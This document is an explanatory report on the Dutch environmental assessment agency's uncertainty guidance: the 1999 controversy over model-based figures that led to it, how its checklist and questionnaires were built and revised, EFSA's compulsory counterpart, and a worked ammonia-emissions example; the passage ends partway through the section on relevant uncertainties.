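# Uncertainty guidance at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency: how it was built, used and judged, and what an AI safety institute could expect from it

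## The Dutch agency, the 1999 affair and the basic concepts

The PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency is a Dutch government institute that reports on the state of the environment, nature and land use and estimates how government policy will affect them. Many of its reports consist largely of numbers, many of which come from computer models. Since 2003 its researchers have had the Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication, a set of checklists and questionnaires for finding, weighing and reporting uncertainty in this work. A second edition followed in 2013. The Guidance goes back to a public quarrel in January 1999, when a statistician accused the institute that then housed the agency of presenting model results as more certain than they were.

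### The agency and its readers

The Dutch state maintains several "planning bureaus", small expert bodies that advise ministers and parliament on the state of the country and the likely effects of policies. The name survives from the 1940s, when the founders of the first one, the economic bureau CPB, had a planned economy in mind. *Government expert organisations in-between logics* (Kunseler, 2017), a doctoral thesis by a researcher at the agency, describes how the environment got its own bureau. In the 1980s members of parliament wanted independent scientific information on environmental policy. RIVM, the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment, had measured and modelled pollution for decades, and in 1996 its environmental assessment branch gained planning bureau status. The branch, known by its Dutch abbreviation MNP, left RIVM in 2005. In 2008 it merged with RPB, a spatial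 planning bureau founded in 2002, to form PBL. By 2017 PBL had about 250 full-time posts, making it the largest of the planning bureaus.

Under a protocol for these bureaus, they alone are responsible for the content and quality of their work, and policymakers must keep out of the research methods. The ministries are nonetheless the main clients. In 1999 the agency's most prominent product was the *Milieubalans*, the yearly State of the Environment report. *Milieubalans in Evenwicht* (Eggink, 2000), the record of a symposium that RIVM held on 7 October 1999, gives a good idea of who read it. The environment ministry's deputy secretary-general called it the minister's annual yardstick for the progress of environmental policy. The cabinet sent parliament a formal response to the report together with the budget. The farmers' organisation LTO and a nature conservation society, which used the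 report and had their own interests in the figures, also sent speakers.

### January 1999

Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, had tried for years to persuade his superiors that the environmental branch relied too much on computer simulation and too little on measurement. On 20 January 1999 he made the case on the opinion page of the national newspaper *Trouw*. The same issue carried an interview with him, from which the paper took its front-page headline. Petersen (2006), in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science*, translates the headline as "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". Petersen, who worked at the agency, gives the fullest account of the affair in English.

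De Kwaadsteniet's argument was narrower than the headline. A measuring station records the concentration of a pollutant at one spot. A model uses estimated emissions to calculate how the pollutant spreads and where it comes down, which gives figures for places where nobody has measured. De Kwaadsteniet argued that the State of the Environment reports contained too many modelled figures that nobody had rigorously compared with observations, mostly because sufficiently detailed observations did not exist. In his view, the way RIVM printed these figures suggested an accuracy it did not have. He thought the institute had drifted towards models because simulation is fast and gives clear, consistent results, and because people who work with it all day can end up in what he called an "imaginary world". He expected more testing against existing and new measurements to make the institute more careful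 in what it told policymakers.

RIVM suspended De Kwaadsteniet at once. It replied officially that a significant part of its environmental research budget went to observation, that it gave no policy recommendations where the uncertainties were too large, and that it had not deliberately left uncertainties out of its reports. It promised to publish information on the uncertainties in later editions. Klaas van Egmond, RIVM's director for the environment, answered at more length. He wrote that models are "condensed knowledge" and that without them nobody could connect a source of pollution with its effects. He added that politicians must often decide before the research is complete, and that the institute's job is to tell them how matters stand, including the uncertainties. Much of this is hard to dispute, but it defends the use of models in general, whereas De Kwaadsteniet had asked for better-tested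 models and more modest presentation of the results.

That Sunday he appeared on the television programme *Buitenhof*. VPRO's *Betrouwbaarheid beleidsonderbouwend onderzoek*, a broadcast on the reliability of research done for government, includes a fragment of the programme. Parliament took up the matter within days. A committee debated it with the environment minister, Jan Pronk, on 11 February, and a plenary debate followed on 9 March. By then members had two new documents. One was a report by RIVM, *Meten, rekenen en onzekerheden* ("Measuring, calculating and uncertainties"), which set out margins of uncertainty for each subject. The other came from RIVM's Supervisory Committee, a panel of scientists that, according to RIVM, had been in place since 1997. The Committee thought the institute could improve its working methods on several points. Its recommendations included evaluating the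 measurement programmes and presenting uncertainties better.

Pronk defended the institute's integrity. According to the record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, he said in the debate that RIVM was free to choose between calculating and measuring, but that the choice depended on funding. Because he had too little money, he said, RIVM would tend to calculate a bit more and measure a bit less. He presented this as a practical constraint rather than an admission of fault. Still, he was agreeing with De Kwaadsteniet that RIVM was moving from measurement towards calculation, and he added lack of funding as a cause, which the op-ed had not put first because it stressed the appeal of simulation.

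Six parties, from the conservative-liberal VVD to the Greens, tabled a motion asking for an outside check on each year's State of the Environment report. Either an independent environmental auditor would add a statement, or the Supervisory Committee would publish a letter on the research methods, the testing of the models and the margins of reliability. Pronk much preferred the letter. He argued that RIVM was already the government's environmental accountant, and that if one accountant's statement needed another's, there would be no end to the checking. He acknowledged that the Committee oversaw RIVM but was not independent of it.

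The evidence for what happened to De Kwaadsteniet himself is thin and comes from the same debate. Remi Poppe, a Socialist member, told the chamber that a court had ordered RIVM to take him back and that the contract for his new post bound him to silence. Pronk would not discuss the employment dispute, which fell under the health ministry. In a letter to parliament of 19 April, Ministerie van VROM's *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting, Ruimtelijke Ordening en Milieubeheer* (1999), he reported that RIVM's management had promised in writing to carry out the Supervisory Committee's recommendations and would appoint a confidential adviser for staff. He added that he would press RIVM to state margins of reliability in the *Milieubalans*. Petersen describes the settlement as an exchange in which RIVM would organise more regular external reviews and communicate uncertainty better, and the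 minister would pay for more monitoring.

### What the reviewers found

During 1999 outside scientists reviewed RIVM's main models, and Van Egmond outlined their conclusions at the October symposium. The scientists judged the instruments generally good enough for analysing trends and testing whether policy was meeting its targets. They noted that the published margins of uncertainty on many subjects relied heavily on expert judgement, and they wanted that judgement written down so that others could check it. They also saw several points where RIVM could refine its instruments.

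This summary is by the director whose work was under review, so it helps that some of the reviewers spoke for themselves on the same day. Eggink records A.A.M. Holtslag of Wageningen, who reviewed the work on acid rain, as saying that nobody had measured deposition on vegetation other than forest, including grassland and peat. For ammonia especially, he wanted more measurements on a finer scale, further quantification of the uncertainties and more publication in scientific journals. His colleague J.H.J. Spiertz, who reviewed the work on nitrate from manure, found that the national models gave very consistent results, while conditions on individual farms varied a great deal and the *Milieubalans* contained little about this variation. He asked RIVM to make its critical assumptions explicit. He also found that there was only limited insight into the quality of the data that other institutes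 supplied.

The reviewers' findings support much of the original charge about presentation. If a margin rests on an undocumented judgement, a reader cannot tell whether it is too narrow. De Kwaadsteniet had complained of something close to this, though the reviewers did not go so far as to call the figures misleading. Support for the charge about measurement varies with the subject. RIVM considered the transport and deposition of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides well understood, with fairly small uncertainties, and it placed the largest ones in ammonia, where the reviewer wanted more data. None of these conclusions supports the accusation of lying, but the reviewers were looking at models and had not set out to judge anyone's motives.

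The first conclusion is also more limited than it sounds, because a model can be "sufficient for trends" even if many of its levels are doubtful. For example, a model that puts ammonia a fifth too high every year would still show correctly whether ammonia is going up or down. RIVM's own speakers said at the symposium that the uncertainty in a trend is often smaller and better known than the uncertainty in an absolute value. The difference matters for policy because a legal limit or a policy target is usually a level.

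RIVM had already made some changes in the 1999 edition, which set developments against a longer period, included text boxes on uncertainty, and left out some figures and tables after a critical selection. Another reason for the trouble, which emerged in the discussion, was that too much of the supporting research sat in internal reports that the wider scientific community did not see. This problem was worst on politically sensitive subjects, where outside scrutiny was most needed, because the pressure to answer policy questions left the least time for publishing.

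An international review, which RIVM had already planned for 2000, came next. Janssen, Petersen and colleagues, who built the Guidance, write in *Towards Guidance in Assessing and Communicating Uncertainties* that the national and international reviews together started the project that produced it. Two remedies were under discussion in 1999, more measurement and better-documented judgement, and the Guidance is clearly a form of the second.

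### Why an error bar falls short

An error bar states a range around a number, ideally with a probability attached. In a 2001 example that Petersen uses, the UN climate panel IPCC estimated that the average surface temperature had risen by 0.6 °C over the preceding hundred years, plus or minus 0.2 °C, with 95% confidence. Scientists at the 1999 symposium asked why the *Milieubalans* had no such intervals. RIVM answered that it could not always define the range so precisely, and that it formed an impression of the total uncertainty from statistical analysis, checks against independent data and expert judgement. Even a perfect interval would have left out much of the uncertainty in these reports, because an interval is valid only if the researchers asked the right question, measured the right thing and made the right assumptions.

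On the choice of question, the symposium's chair, Jacqueline Cramer, gave the example of the Betuwelijn, a freight railway across the Netherlands. The political decision concerned one line and its costs, not Dutch freight transport as a whole in its international setting, and this left out alternatives that one would have liked to compare. Researchers call this way of setting the question the framing of a problem. Even a very accurate estimate of the railway's cost would not reveal the options that the framing excluded.

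The choice of indicator, the quantity that stands for what people care about, also matters. Around Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, the legal method for calculating noise ignored any aircraft quieter than 65 decibels. As airlines bought quieter planes, the calculation left out more and more flights that people on the ground still heard. A 1996 survey found more annoyance than the official measure implied, including severe annoyance outside the legal noise zone. The official figure could therefore understate the problem even when it was calculated without error.

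Assumptions can do similar damage. In the Schiphol case, experts had two models of where a crashing aircraft would come down. One produced a cigar-shaped risk area and the other an onion-shaped one, so the number of homes inside differed. Nobody had settled which model was better. A margin calculated within either model does not account for the other, and a reader who sees only one model's results cannot know that the choice of model mattered.

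Gaps in knowledge are the most awkward, because there may be nothing from which to calculate a margin. The missing ammonia measurements on grassland are a modest case, since researchers could still take them. Farmers' response to new manure rules was harder to predict, and participants at the symposium named it as a major problem in forecasting the rules' effects. Petersen adds that researchers often cannot quantify a simulation's reliability, and must then judge it qualitatively and consider the uncertainties they have not yet estimated.

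The size of a margin also doesn't determine whether it matters. The LTO speaker asked whether the 10% given in a text box was good or bad. The environment ministry had a partial answer for acid rain. Deposition in parts of the country exceeded 7,000 acid equivalents per hectare a year, more than five times the target of 1,400, so the exact figure made no difference to policy. The same margin would matter a great deal once deposition came near the target.

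Some of those present doubted that politicians weighed uncertainties in any case. Petersen responds with the example of the Mediterranean Action Plan, a 1970s agreement against marine pollution. Its makers relied partly on ecological simulations that were not very reliable, and they never discussed the uncertainties openly. He argues that an open discussion would not necessarily have changed their decision but would have given it a firmer basis, such as an explicit choice for precaution. The argument is reasonable but hypothetical, and he offers no case in which a government discussed uncertainties openly and fared better.

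### Post-normal science

For help with all this, the agency turned to the school of Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, two philosophers of science. Since the 1980s they had argued that the usual picture of science advising government, in which researchers supply hard facts and politicians add the soft values, breaks down on problems such as climate change, where the decision cannot wait, much is at stake, people disagree about values, and the facts are uncertain. They gave the name "post-normal science" to the way of working they thought such problems require. Researchers who work this way examine and report the quality of the evidence in its own right, do not claim to be free of values, and include reviewers from outside their specialism who have a stake or relevant knowledge. Funtowicz and Ravetz meant this as a programme for science at large, and one can doubt that science at large needs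 it. Petersen leaves that question open and makes the smaller claim that whoever advises on such problems has a duty to assess the uncertainties as well as the issue, and to communicate both. The agency commissioned the Guidance from a team under Jeroen van der Sluijs of Utrecht University, and Janssen and colleagues include Ravetz himself. There were other influences too. RIVM (2001) documents several years of research on uncertainty with ICIS, an institute at Maastricht University, for the agency's reports on the future of the environment.

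Two tools in the Guidance came from this circle and its neighbours. Funtowicz and Ravetz devised NUSAP, a notation that supplements a number and its unit with its spread, an assessment of its reliability and a "pedigree", a set of scores for how well the number is supported. The Walker typology, named after the policy analyst Warren Walker, sorts uncertainties by where in a study they arise, how deep they are, and whether they come from limited knowledge or from variability in the world.

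## Writing the guidance and making it part of project work

RIVM commissioned the Guidance in September 2001. Janssen and colleagues write that it was to cover a whole environmental assessment, from defining the problem to writing the report, because researchers can overlook or hide an important uncertainty at any stage. It was meant to give a team a ranked list of the uncertainties in its study, early warning of where it would run into trouble, and advice on how to estimate those uncertainties and explain them to other scientists, ministries and the public. Reducing the uncertainties was not an aim. *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (Van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003), the long questionnaire that came out of the project, was meant above all to help analysts see what an uncertainty could mean for policy and avoid the pitfalls of ignoring it.

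### From a long questionnaire to a short checklist

Van der Sluijs and his team began with a sketch of the guidance, which they took to a workshop of uncertainty specialists in October 2001. They used the comments to draft a detailed questionnaire, and presented it to RIVM employees at a second workshop in November. The staff generally considered it a very thorough basis for assessing uncertainty, but many thought it too comprehensive to apply easily in every case. They wanted something shorter and more practical that they could apply in more or less depth, with advice on what to do about the uncertainties they found.

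The version published in 2003 shows why. Just to frame the problem, the analyst describes it, its history and its links with other problems, states what falls outside its boundary and how one would measure success, and decides whether the burden of proof lies with those who call for action or those who oppose it. The analyst then lists the metaphors people use for the problem and tries to sum up the frame in a slogan. After identifying the other parties involved, the analyst may go through the questions again from each party's perspective. This could be worthwhile in a long study of a contested problem, but someone with two weeks to update an emission figure would be unlikely to finish it.

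The team kept the long questionnaire and in 2002 began writing shorter documents to precede it. The Mini-Checklist was a brief list of the main points, and the Quickscan was a mid-length questionnaire with a list of hints and recommended actions. Petersen and his agency colleague Janssen led the writing of these short documents, while Van der Sluijs and his Utrecht colleague James Risbey led the long one. The parts that staff would use most therefore came largely from people who worked at the agency and knew its projects. The only account of the November workshop is by the developers, who don't say how many people attended or objected. Still, they had little reason to invent a complaint about their own draft, and they changed the draft because of it.

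### How one component leads to the next

The team starts with the Mini-Checklist, six statements that each describe how it has handled a theme, such as the framing of the problem or the quality of the available knowledge. In the version printed in the second edition of *Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (Petersen, Janssen and colleagues, 2013), the team first marks each statement as "mostly", "partly" or "hardly" true of its study. It then decides whether the theme needs more work and writes down a reason either way. If more work is needed, the team goes to the Quickscan question with the same number.

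The rating and the decision are separate, so a team can mark "hardly" and still stop there, provided it gives a reason. For example, a team updating a yearly series may have hardly considered other ways of framing the problem. It might write that the client fixed the definition years ago and needs figures that readers can compare with last year's. A reviewer may find this a poor reason, but can dispute it because it is written down. The scientists who examined RIVM's models in 1999 had similarly asked for expert judgements to be written down.

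With the Quickscan, the team works out its answer on a theme and consults the hints. If the available knowledge is too weak for the question, for example, the advice is to tell the end user as early as possible, adjust the study and document the decision. Van der Sluijs and colleagues also describe having different people on a project fill in the Quickscan separately and compare their answers, which brings out disagreements about the problem before anybody has built a model around one view of it.

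Some of the hints refer the reader to the Detailed Guidance, the later name for the long questionnaire, or to the Tool Catalogue for Uncertainty Assessment. The Detailed Guidance is for teams with the time and mandate for a deeper analysis, and it includes a glossary. The Tool Catalogue describes techniques such as sensitivity analysis, in which researchers vary a model's inputs to see how much the result changes. For each technique, it lists the purpose, strengths, limitations, required resources and common pitfalls, and where to find software, examples and experts.

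Janssen and colleagues expected project leaders to work mostly with the Mini-Checklist and the Quickscan, and team members, researchers and policy advisers to consult the Detailed Guidance more often. They also had outsiders in mind, such as stakeholders who help review a study. A team could use the components to plan its treatment of uncertainty at the start of a project, carry out the plan during the work, and review the result afterwards. Van der Sluijs and colleagues warned that analysts should not use the questionnaire so rigidly that it misleads them or gives them a false sense of security, and that some important issues would always fall outside it.

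### Matching the effort to the study

How far a team should follow this route depends mainly on how much the uncertainty matters and what resources the team has. The table reproduced here gives the advice of Petersen and colleagues, with the names written out. "Communication guide" stands for the Guide for Uncertainty Communication, which was added to the series later. The brackets evidently mark optional components.

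| Resources available | Uncertainty of small importance | Uncertainty of average importance | Uncertainty of large importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Mini-Checklist | Mini-Checklist (+ Quickscan + communication guide) | Mini-Checklist + Quickscan + communication guide |
| Average | Mini-Checklist + Quickscan | Mini-Checklist + Quickscan (+ communication guide) | Mini-Checklist + Quickscan + communication guide (+ Detailed Guidance) |
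| Many | Mini-Checklist + Quickscan | Mini-Checklist + Quickscan + communication guide (+ Detailed Guidance) | Mini-Checklist + Quickscan + communication guide + Detailed Guidance |

The top right cell of the table covers projects with few resources and an uncertainty of large importance. For example, a minister might want to know within two weeks whether ammonia deposition in a nature reserve will fall below a legal limit, and the estimate is just under it. The team has no time for new measurements or the long questionnaire, and the table does not list the Detailed Guidance as an option for this cell. The team uses the Mini-Checklist and the Quickscan to find the weakest points in the estimate. It then puts its remaining effort into making sure the minister understands that deposition could easily turn out to be above the limit.

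The bottom left cell covers projects with many resources and an uncertainty of small importance, such as a well-funded study of a pollutant that monitoring stations measure reliably and that is far below its limit. The guidance advises the team to fill in only the Mini-Checklist and the Quickscan, as it would with an average budget. This seems right, since no plausible error would change the policy conclusion.

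To find its column, a team has to know how important the uncertainty is, which is part of what the Guidance should help it discover. This is circular, but not fatally so, because the Mini-Checklist appears in every cell and a team can move to another column as it learns more. But a team that trusts its model for the wrong reasons will tend to place itself on the left, and if it is also short of money, it need only respond to six statements. De Kwaadsteniet complained in 1999 about people who trusted their models too much, and they are the most likely to make this mistake.

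### Management, procedures and training

Janssen and colleagues thought that the success of the Guidance would depend on both its content and conditions inside the agency. They called the commitment of senior management crucial, because staff will not spend time on uncertainty if their superiors do not consider it relevant. They argued this but did not measure it. The Guidance concentrates on uncertainties that matter for policy, which was supposed to make the relevance of this work plain. RIVM's promises to the minister in 1999 gave managers another reason to commit.

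The second condition was a place in standard project management, which the agency addressed by formally entering the Guidance in its quality assurance system. This was probably the most important of the measures, because without it each project leader would have had to decide whether to use the Guidance, usually with a deadline approaching. But Janssen and colleagues describe no check on whether teams filled in the documents carefully, or at all, and a standard procedure can easily become a form that people rush through at the end of a project.

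Users also needed training and some reason to believe that the Guidance would benefit them. When Janssen and colleagues wrote their paper, the agency was developing training sessions for its staff and building a web version for quick access to the Guidance's various parts. They hoped to add a network of experts and a database of examples of good practice. The web version did appear. PBL's *Gedetailleerde leidraad* ("Detailed guidance") is an online edition of the long questionnaire, and the second edition of the Guidance refers readers to a web application. Janssen and colleagues wrote that the agency had only begun to put these ideas into practice and that an evaluation would follow once it had done so more fully.

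### The second edition

Petersen and colleagues published the second edition in December 2013, "after a decade of fruitful use", according to the agency's announcement. Judging whether the use was fruitful requires evidence from the staff, but the revision shows which parts the agency thought worth working on.

In the first edition, the hints and actions filled a separate volume, so readers had to go back and forth between the questions and the advice. The second edition merges a shortened version of that volume with revised versions of the Mini-Checklist and the Quickscan, and puts each hint directly under its question. This did more to address the 2001 complaint about length, because a project leader could now find everything needed for an ordinary study in one booklet of fewer than 40 pages.

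The editors also removed some advice on involving stakeholders. The first edition had a table that linked features of a problem to forms of participation. For example, if people disagreed about a policy's goals, the advice was to involve them or their views in defining the problem. In 2013 the editors replaced that table with a simpler one, in which the team notes what each party could add to the study. They also referred readers to a separate *Stakeholder Participation Guidance*, which the agency had published with Radboud University in 2008.

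The 2013 edition also expands Janssen and colleagues' text on the choice of indicators to cover "visualisations", meaning images in studies that explore a problem through design. The merger with the spatial planning bureau in 2008 probably explains this, since planners often work with maps and sketches of a possible future. The edition also includes a prompt for surprises, in which the team imagines that some years from now the problem has become much worse than expected, looks for a plausible explanation, and considers whether it still stands by its earlier judgements of uncertainty.

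Between the two editions, the agency added a checklist on uncertainty in maps and other spatial information (2006) and a background report on communicating uncertainty (2007) to the series. The short communication guide followed in 2013. All three deal wholly or partly with presentation, the subject of the 1999 quarrel. The Detailed Guidance and the Tool Catalogue remained in the series in their 2003 and 2004 versions. After ten years, the agency had revised the short documents and added to the advice on communication, but had not produced a new edition of the questionnaire with which the project began.

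### A compulsory rule at EFSA

The agency made the Guidance a standard part of project work but largely let the team decide how deeply to analyse uncertainty. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) went further. It advises the European Commission and the member states on risks in food and in animal and plant health, using assessments by panels of scientific experts and their working groups. In 2006 its Scientific Committee had only "strongly encouraged" the panels to evaluate uncertainties systematically. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) declared that applying their rules was "unconditional". Assessors must state in every assessment which sources of uncertainty they have identified and how these together affect the conclusion.

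Assessors remain free to choose their methods, and the minimum required of them can be very small. Many EFSA assessments, especially of products that need approval before sale, follow a fixed procedure that already allows for the usual uncertainties through safety factors and cautious assumptions. In these cases assessors check for anything unusual and, if they find nothing, only have to report that. There is a streamlined approach for urgent requests.

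EFSA met resistance when it tried out a draft of its guidance for a year from 2016. Every panel and unit had to apply the draft to at least one assessment. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) report in the supporting opinion, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessment*, that participants had misgivings about putting numbers on uncertainty, particularly where the numbers would rest on expert judgement. Some thought the exercise irrelevant to certain types of assessment, and there were concerns about time.

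The Scientific Committee gave five reasons for keeping the rule universal. Conclusions must rest on evidence, and nobody can weigh evidence without considering its uncertainties. Decision-makers need to know how far they can rely on an assessment. EFSA's founding regulation requires transparency. The other two reasons are replies to objections. Where the law requires a plain yes or no, assessors and decision-makers can agree beforehand on how much certainty a yes needs, and where time is short, assessors can scale the analysis down. The Committee also said that assessors should express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible in numbers and describe the rest in words.

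A trial case on pesticides best shows what a compulsory rule can gain. Pedersen (2017), in *Pilot study on uncertainty analysis in EFSA Reasoned Opinions*, assessed an invented pesticide on several crops. The standard calculation put short-term intake from cauliflower at 104.3% of the toxicological limit, so EFSA could not have ruled out a risk to consumers. Potatoes passed, at 98.4%. Pedersen then considered uncertainties that the standard procedure does not cover. People cook some of their cauliflower, and allowing for this, Pedersen judged it 90–99% probable that even the worst-case intake would stay below the limit. For potatoes, a conversion factor was in doubt, and Pedersen put the probability of exceeding the limit at 33–66%. Cauliflower now looked safer than potatoes. Under a voluntary rule, a team might well not have re-examined the potatoes, because they had passed.

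Pedersen used fictitious data and set the probabilities by personal judgement, without a formal procedure for consulting experts, so the case demonstrates a method but cannot establish how often real assessments would change in this way. Pedersen found the sensitivity analysis easy to apply but expected the probability judgements to be among the harder things to introduce. Pedersen concluded that routine pesticide work might need its own practical procedures.

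Training added to the work. Wipfler, Brock and colleagues (2017), in *Specialised training courses on certain aspects of food safety risk assessment*, report on three 16-hour courses that 83 people attended in April and May 2016. This took about 1,300 hours of participants' time, excluding travel and preparation. The participants worked on assessments they had brought from the trial, and the organisers passed their comments to the people writing the draft. The course then needed updating to match the final text. Benford and colleagues recommend that at least one expert in every panel and working group be trained in the rules, and that all assessors learn the basics of judging probabilities.

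At the end of the trial, EFSA held an internal workshop that had much the same outcome as RIVM's in November 2001. The participants agreed on a much shorter, practical document that assessors could use on its own, and the long draft became the supporting opinion. Both agencies put a short text in front of a long one, although EFSA was making its rule compulsory and RIVM was designing something for staff to use at different depths. People seem to want a short text whether or not they have a choice about using it.

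EFSA planned to introduce the unconditional rule in stages. Its *New uncertainty approach to make advice 'more transparent and robust'* (2018) said the rule would apply to general scientific areas from autumn 2018 and to regulated products, such as pesticides and food additives, at some later stage. The project history in EFSA's *Uncertainty in scientific assessments*, which runs to August 2023, gives no date when the rule began to apply to regulated products.

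Later evidence on the benefits is favourable but weak. EFSA reported in 2018 that officials who decide on plant health measures found explicit uncertainty analysis helpful. In November 2021 it held a two-day workshop with officials from the Commission and the member states, who said accessible information on uncertainty was useful and suggested improvements. *Degree of certainty in scientific advice* (Sahlin, Hart and Zilliacus, 2022) reports on that workshop. Hart had helped to write the rules and had taught the 2016 courses. None of this evidence compares decisions made with explicit uncertainty analysis to decisions made without it.

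EFSA's rule is also narrower than the Dutch Guidance. Benford and colleagues place uncertainty about the framing of the question outside EFSA's remit, and assessors who find the question unclear must refer it back to the decision-makers. This makes a universal duty easier to define and check. But an EFSA panel would have no duty to analyse the sort of problem Cramer saw in the Betuwelijn, where the question left out the alternatives. A Dutch team would consider it under the first statement of the Mini-Checklist.

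## Working through the checklist and questionnaire

The Mini-Checklist has six themes: framing, stakeholders, indicators, the knowledge base, the relevant uncertainties and communication. The following example shows what a team has to do for each.

### An invented example

In this invented case, the environment ministry asks the agency whether the country's ammonia emissions stayed below the legal ceiling of 128 kilotonnes last year. Nobody can measure the ammonia escaping from every barn and field, so the team calculates it from the number of animals, the amount of manure, and the share of nitrogen that escapes under each way of storing and spreading the manure. The team estimates emissions at 120 kilotonnes, with a 95% range of plus or minus 20. It writes in the draft summary that emissions were below the ceiling.

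The range of 100 to 140 kilotonnes includes the ceiling. To estimate the probability that emissions exceeded the ceiling, the team assumes a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 120. 95% of the probability then lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is 20 / 1.96, or about 10.2 kilotonnes. The ceiling is 8 kilotonnes above the estimate, or about 0.78 standard deviations (8 / 10.2). Under this distribution, the probability that emissions exceeded the ceiling is about 22%.

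The chance that emissions exceeded the ceiling is therefore more than one in five, so "below the ceiling" needs a qualifier, and "probably below" would be fair. With the same range, the estimate would have to be about 111 kilotonnes for the chance to fall to 5%.

### Mostly, partly or hardly

Each statement in the Mini-Checklist combines several claims. To mark the statement on framing as "mostly", a team should have considered other people's frames and its own, links with other problems, aspects that the research questions omit, the study's role in the policy process, and earlier studies. A team that did four of these well and ignored the fifth might still mark "mostly", even if the fifth is the one that matters. The scale also has no thresholds, so two project leaders could easily mark the same study differently.

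This makes the written reason more informative than the mark. A reviewer can check "No, because the law prescribes the indicator", whereas "No, because this is not relevant" only repeats the decision. The team may also limit further work to certain points of a statement, which helps when it has neglected only one.

The Dutch text of the second edition is slightly more lenient than the English. *Leidraad voor Omgaan met Onzekerheden* (Petersen, Janssen and colleagues, 2014) asks whether further work is *gewenst* (desirable), whereas the English text has "required". A busy team could more easily justify stopping under the Dutch wording, since work can be desirable but not worth the time.

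### Problem framing

In the Quickscan, the team writes down how the project defines the problem and how the end user sees it, and compares the two. It then looks for other ways to frame the problem and for related problems. It also records what the study is for, such as evaluating an existing policy, drawing attention to a new problem or checking other people's findings.

The ministry wants to know whether the national total of ammonia emissions stays within the limit. A nature organisation would care more about how much ammonia reaches vulnerable heathland, which depends on where farmers emit it. A farmers' organisation might care mainly about the cost of further measures. Ammonia is also linked to water quality, because manure that stays in the soil can add nitrate to the groundwater. The team marks "partly". It decides against further work because the ministry needs a verdict on compliance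 and a study of nature areas would require different data.

This is a usable answer because it names what the study leaves out and gives a reason. If the team had copied the ministry's question into the form, there would have been nothing to compare it with. Petersen and colleagues advise teams to discuss such omissions with the end user at the start, and to consider whether including the missing aspects would have changed the conclusions. In the example, the verdict on the ceiling would be the same, but the report should warn readers not to infer from it that the heathland is safe.

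Another hint is to phrase research questions, where possible and appropriate, as hypotheses that evidence could disprove. For example, a team could test the hypothesis "National emissions did not exceed 128 kilotonnes last year" instead of asking "How is the ammonia problem developing?", which it could answer without mentioning the emissions ceiling.

### Stakeholders

The team needs to know who has an interest in the problem, how they see it and what they disagree about. It then decides whom to involve, at what stage and how. Petersen and colleagues recommend answering this question before the one on framing, since other parties are the main source of other frames.

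The Quickscan has a table for this, with rows for thirteen kinds of party, from international institutions to the media. For each party, the team enters its view of the problem and what its involvement could add, such as knowledge for the study, support for it, or a better understanding among the parties. For example, the ammonia team might write that the farmers' organisation considers the ceiling too strict, knows which spreading equipment its members use, and could supply this information before the calculations start. The entry would also help the team remember that the organisation would benefit from a low estimate.

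The Detailed Guidance suggests two ways for a team to identify the parties if it does not already know them. The team can count how often each group appears in the agency's press clippings, or it can telephone people involved in the problem and ask them to name others, including some they disagree with, until hardly any new names come up. The clippings will miss anyone the press has ignored, and the calls are likely to miss people without an organisation, such as residents near a large farm.

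According to PBL's *Stakeholder Participation Guidance Checklist* (2008), participation in an evaluation of past policy is mainly useful when defining the problem, gathering knowledge and reviewing the results. The ammonia team asks the farmers' organisation for data and invites both it and the nature organisation to comment on the draft. The team marks "mostly" and does nothing further, because it knows the parties and their disagreements well from previous years.

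Petersen and colleagues also warn that if stakeholders consider a problem unimportant, researchers may be tempted to present their results as more certain than they are, and that this can backfire. The warning recalls the accusation of 1999. An ammonia team that expects farmers to dismiss its work might well prefer the firm sentence in the draft.

### Indicators

Under the third theme, the team has to justify its choice of indicators, consider alternatives, and know how much support the indicators have among scientists, politicians and the public. According to the hints, the team should state the indicators' shortcomings explicitly and could involve stakeholders in the choice. It should also consider why people might reject an indicator and how the team would respond.

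In the example, the law defines the ceiling in kilotonnes of national emissions, so the team cannot choose another indicator for its verdict, but it can still consider reporting others as well. Ammonia concentrations in the air are measurable, but they also depend on wind, rain and ammonia from abroad. Deposition on nature areas is closer to what the nature organisation cares about, but calculating it requires another model. Because the law fixes the indicator, the team marks "mostly" and goes no further. It explains in the report that a national total contains no information about local damage.

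"We always use this indicator" is a poor justification, as the official noise measure at Schiphol showed. A long series is valuable for comparison, but if the team keeps an indicator for that reason, it should say so and check whether the indicator still represents the problem.

### Knowledge base

For the fourth theme, the team compares the quality of knowledge it needs with the quality it has. A project leader who writes "we used the best available data" has not completed this comparison, because the best available data may still be too poor to answer the question.

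The ammonia team can quantify both the uncertainty it could accept and the uncertainty it has. Suppose it agrees with the ministry to report "below the ceiling" without qualification only if the chance of an exceedance is at most 5%. With an estimate of 120 kilotonnes, this would require a 95% range of about plus or minus 9.5 kilotonnes. The actual range is plus or minus 20, so the team would have to roughly halve the uncertainty. Most of it comes from the share of nitrogen that escapes during spreading, for which there are few field measurements, so better livestock counts would not be enough. A new measurement campaign would take two years, which is too long because the ministry wants its answer in two months.

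The team marks "partly" and decides that the issue needs further work. It tells the ministry at once that it cannot give a reliable yes or no, and they change the assignment to estimating how likely compliance is. Petersen and colleagues also want teams to state in the report any assumptions that bridge a gap in knowledge, and how these affect the policy advice. The ammonia team assumes that all farmers follow the rules for spreading manure, which nobody has checked. A note on the missing measurements could help whoever plans the next study.

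The Dutch edition covers the adequacy of methods as well as knowledge. It also advises teams to look beyond disputes between large scientific camps and consider individuals at the edge of the mainstream, who often pursue a controversy through the media. The agency had good reason to include this advice, given its experience with De Kwaadsteniet. It is useful for the team to ask whether such a critic has a point that affects the policy advice, even if few colleagues agree.

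### Relevant uncertainties

The Quickscan's fifth question starts with how the study should deal with uncertainty. A team may expect uncertainty to play no significant role, or it may decide to test the robustness of its conclusions, give ranges for the main results, or find out how much each source contributes to the uncertainty. It may choose different options for different indicators, and must briefly give its reasons.

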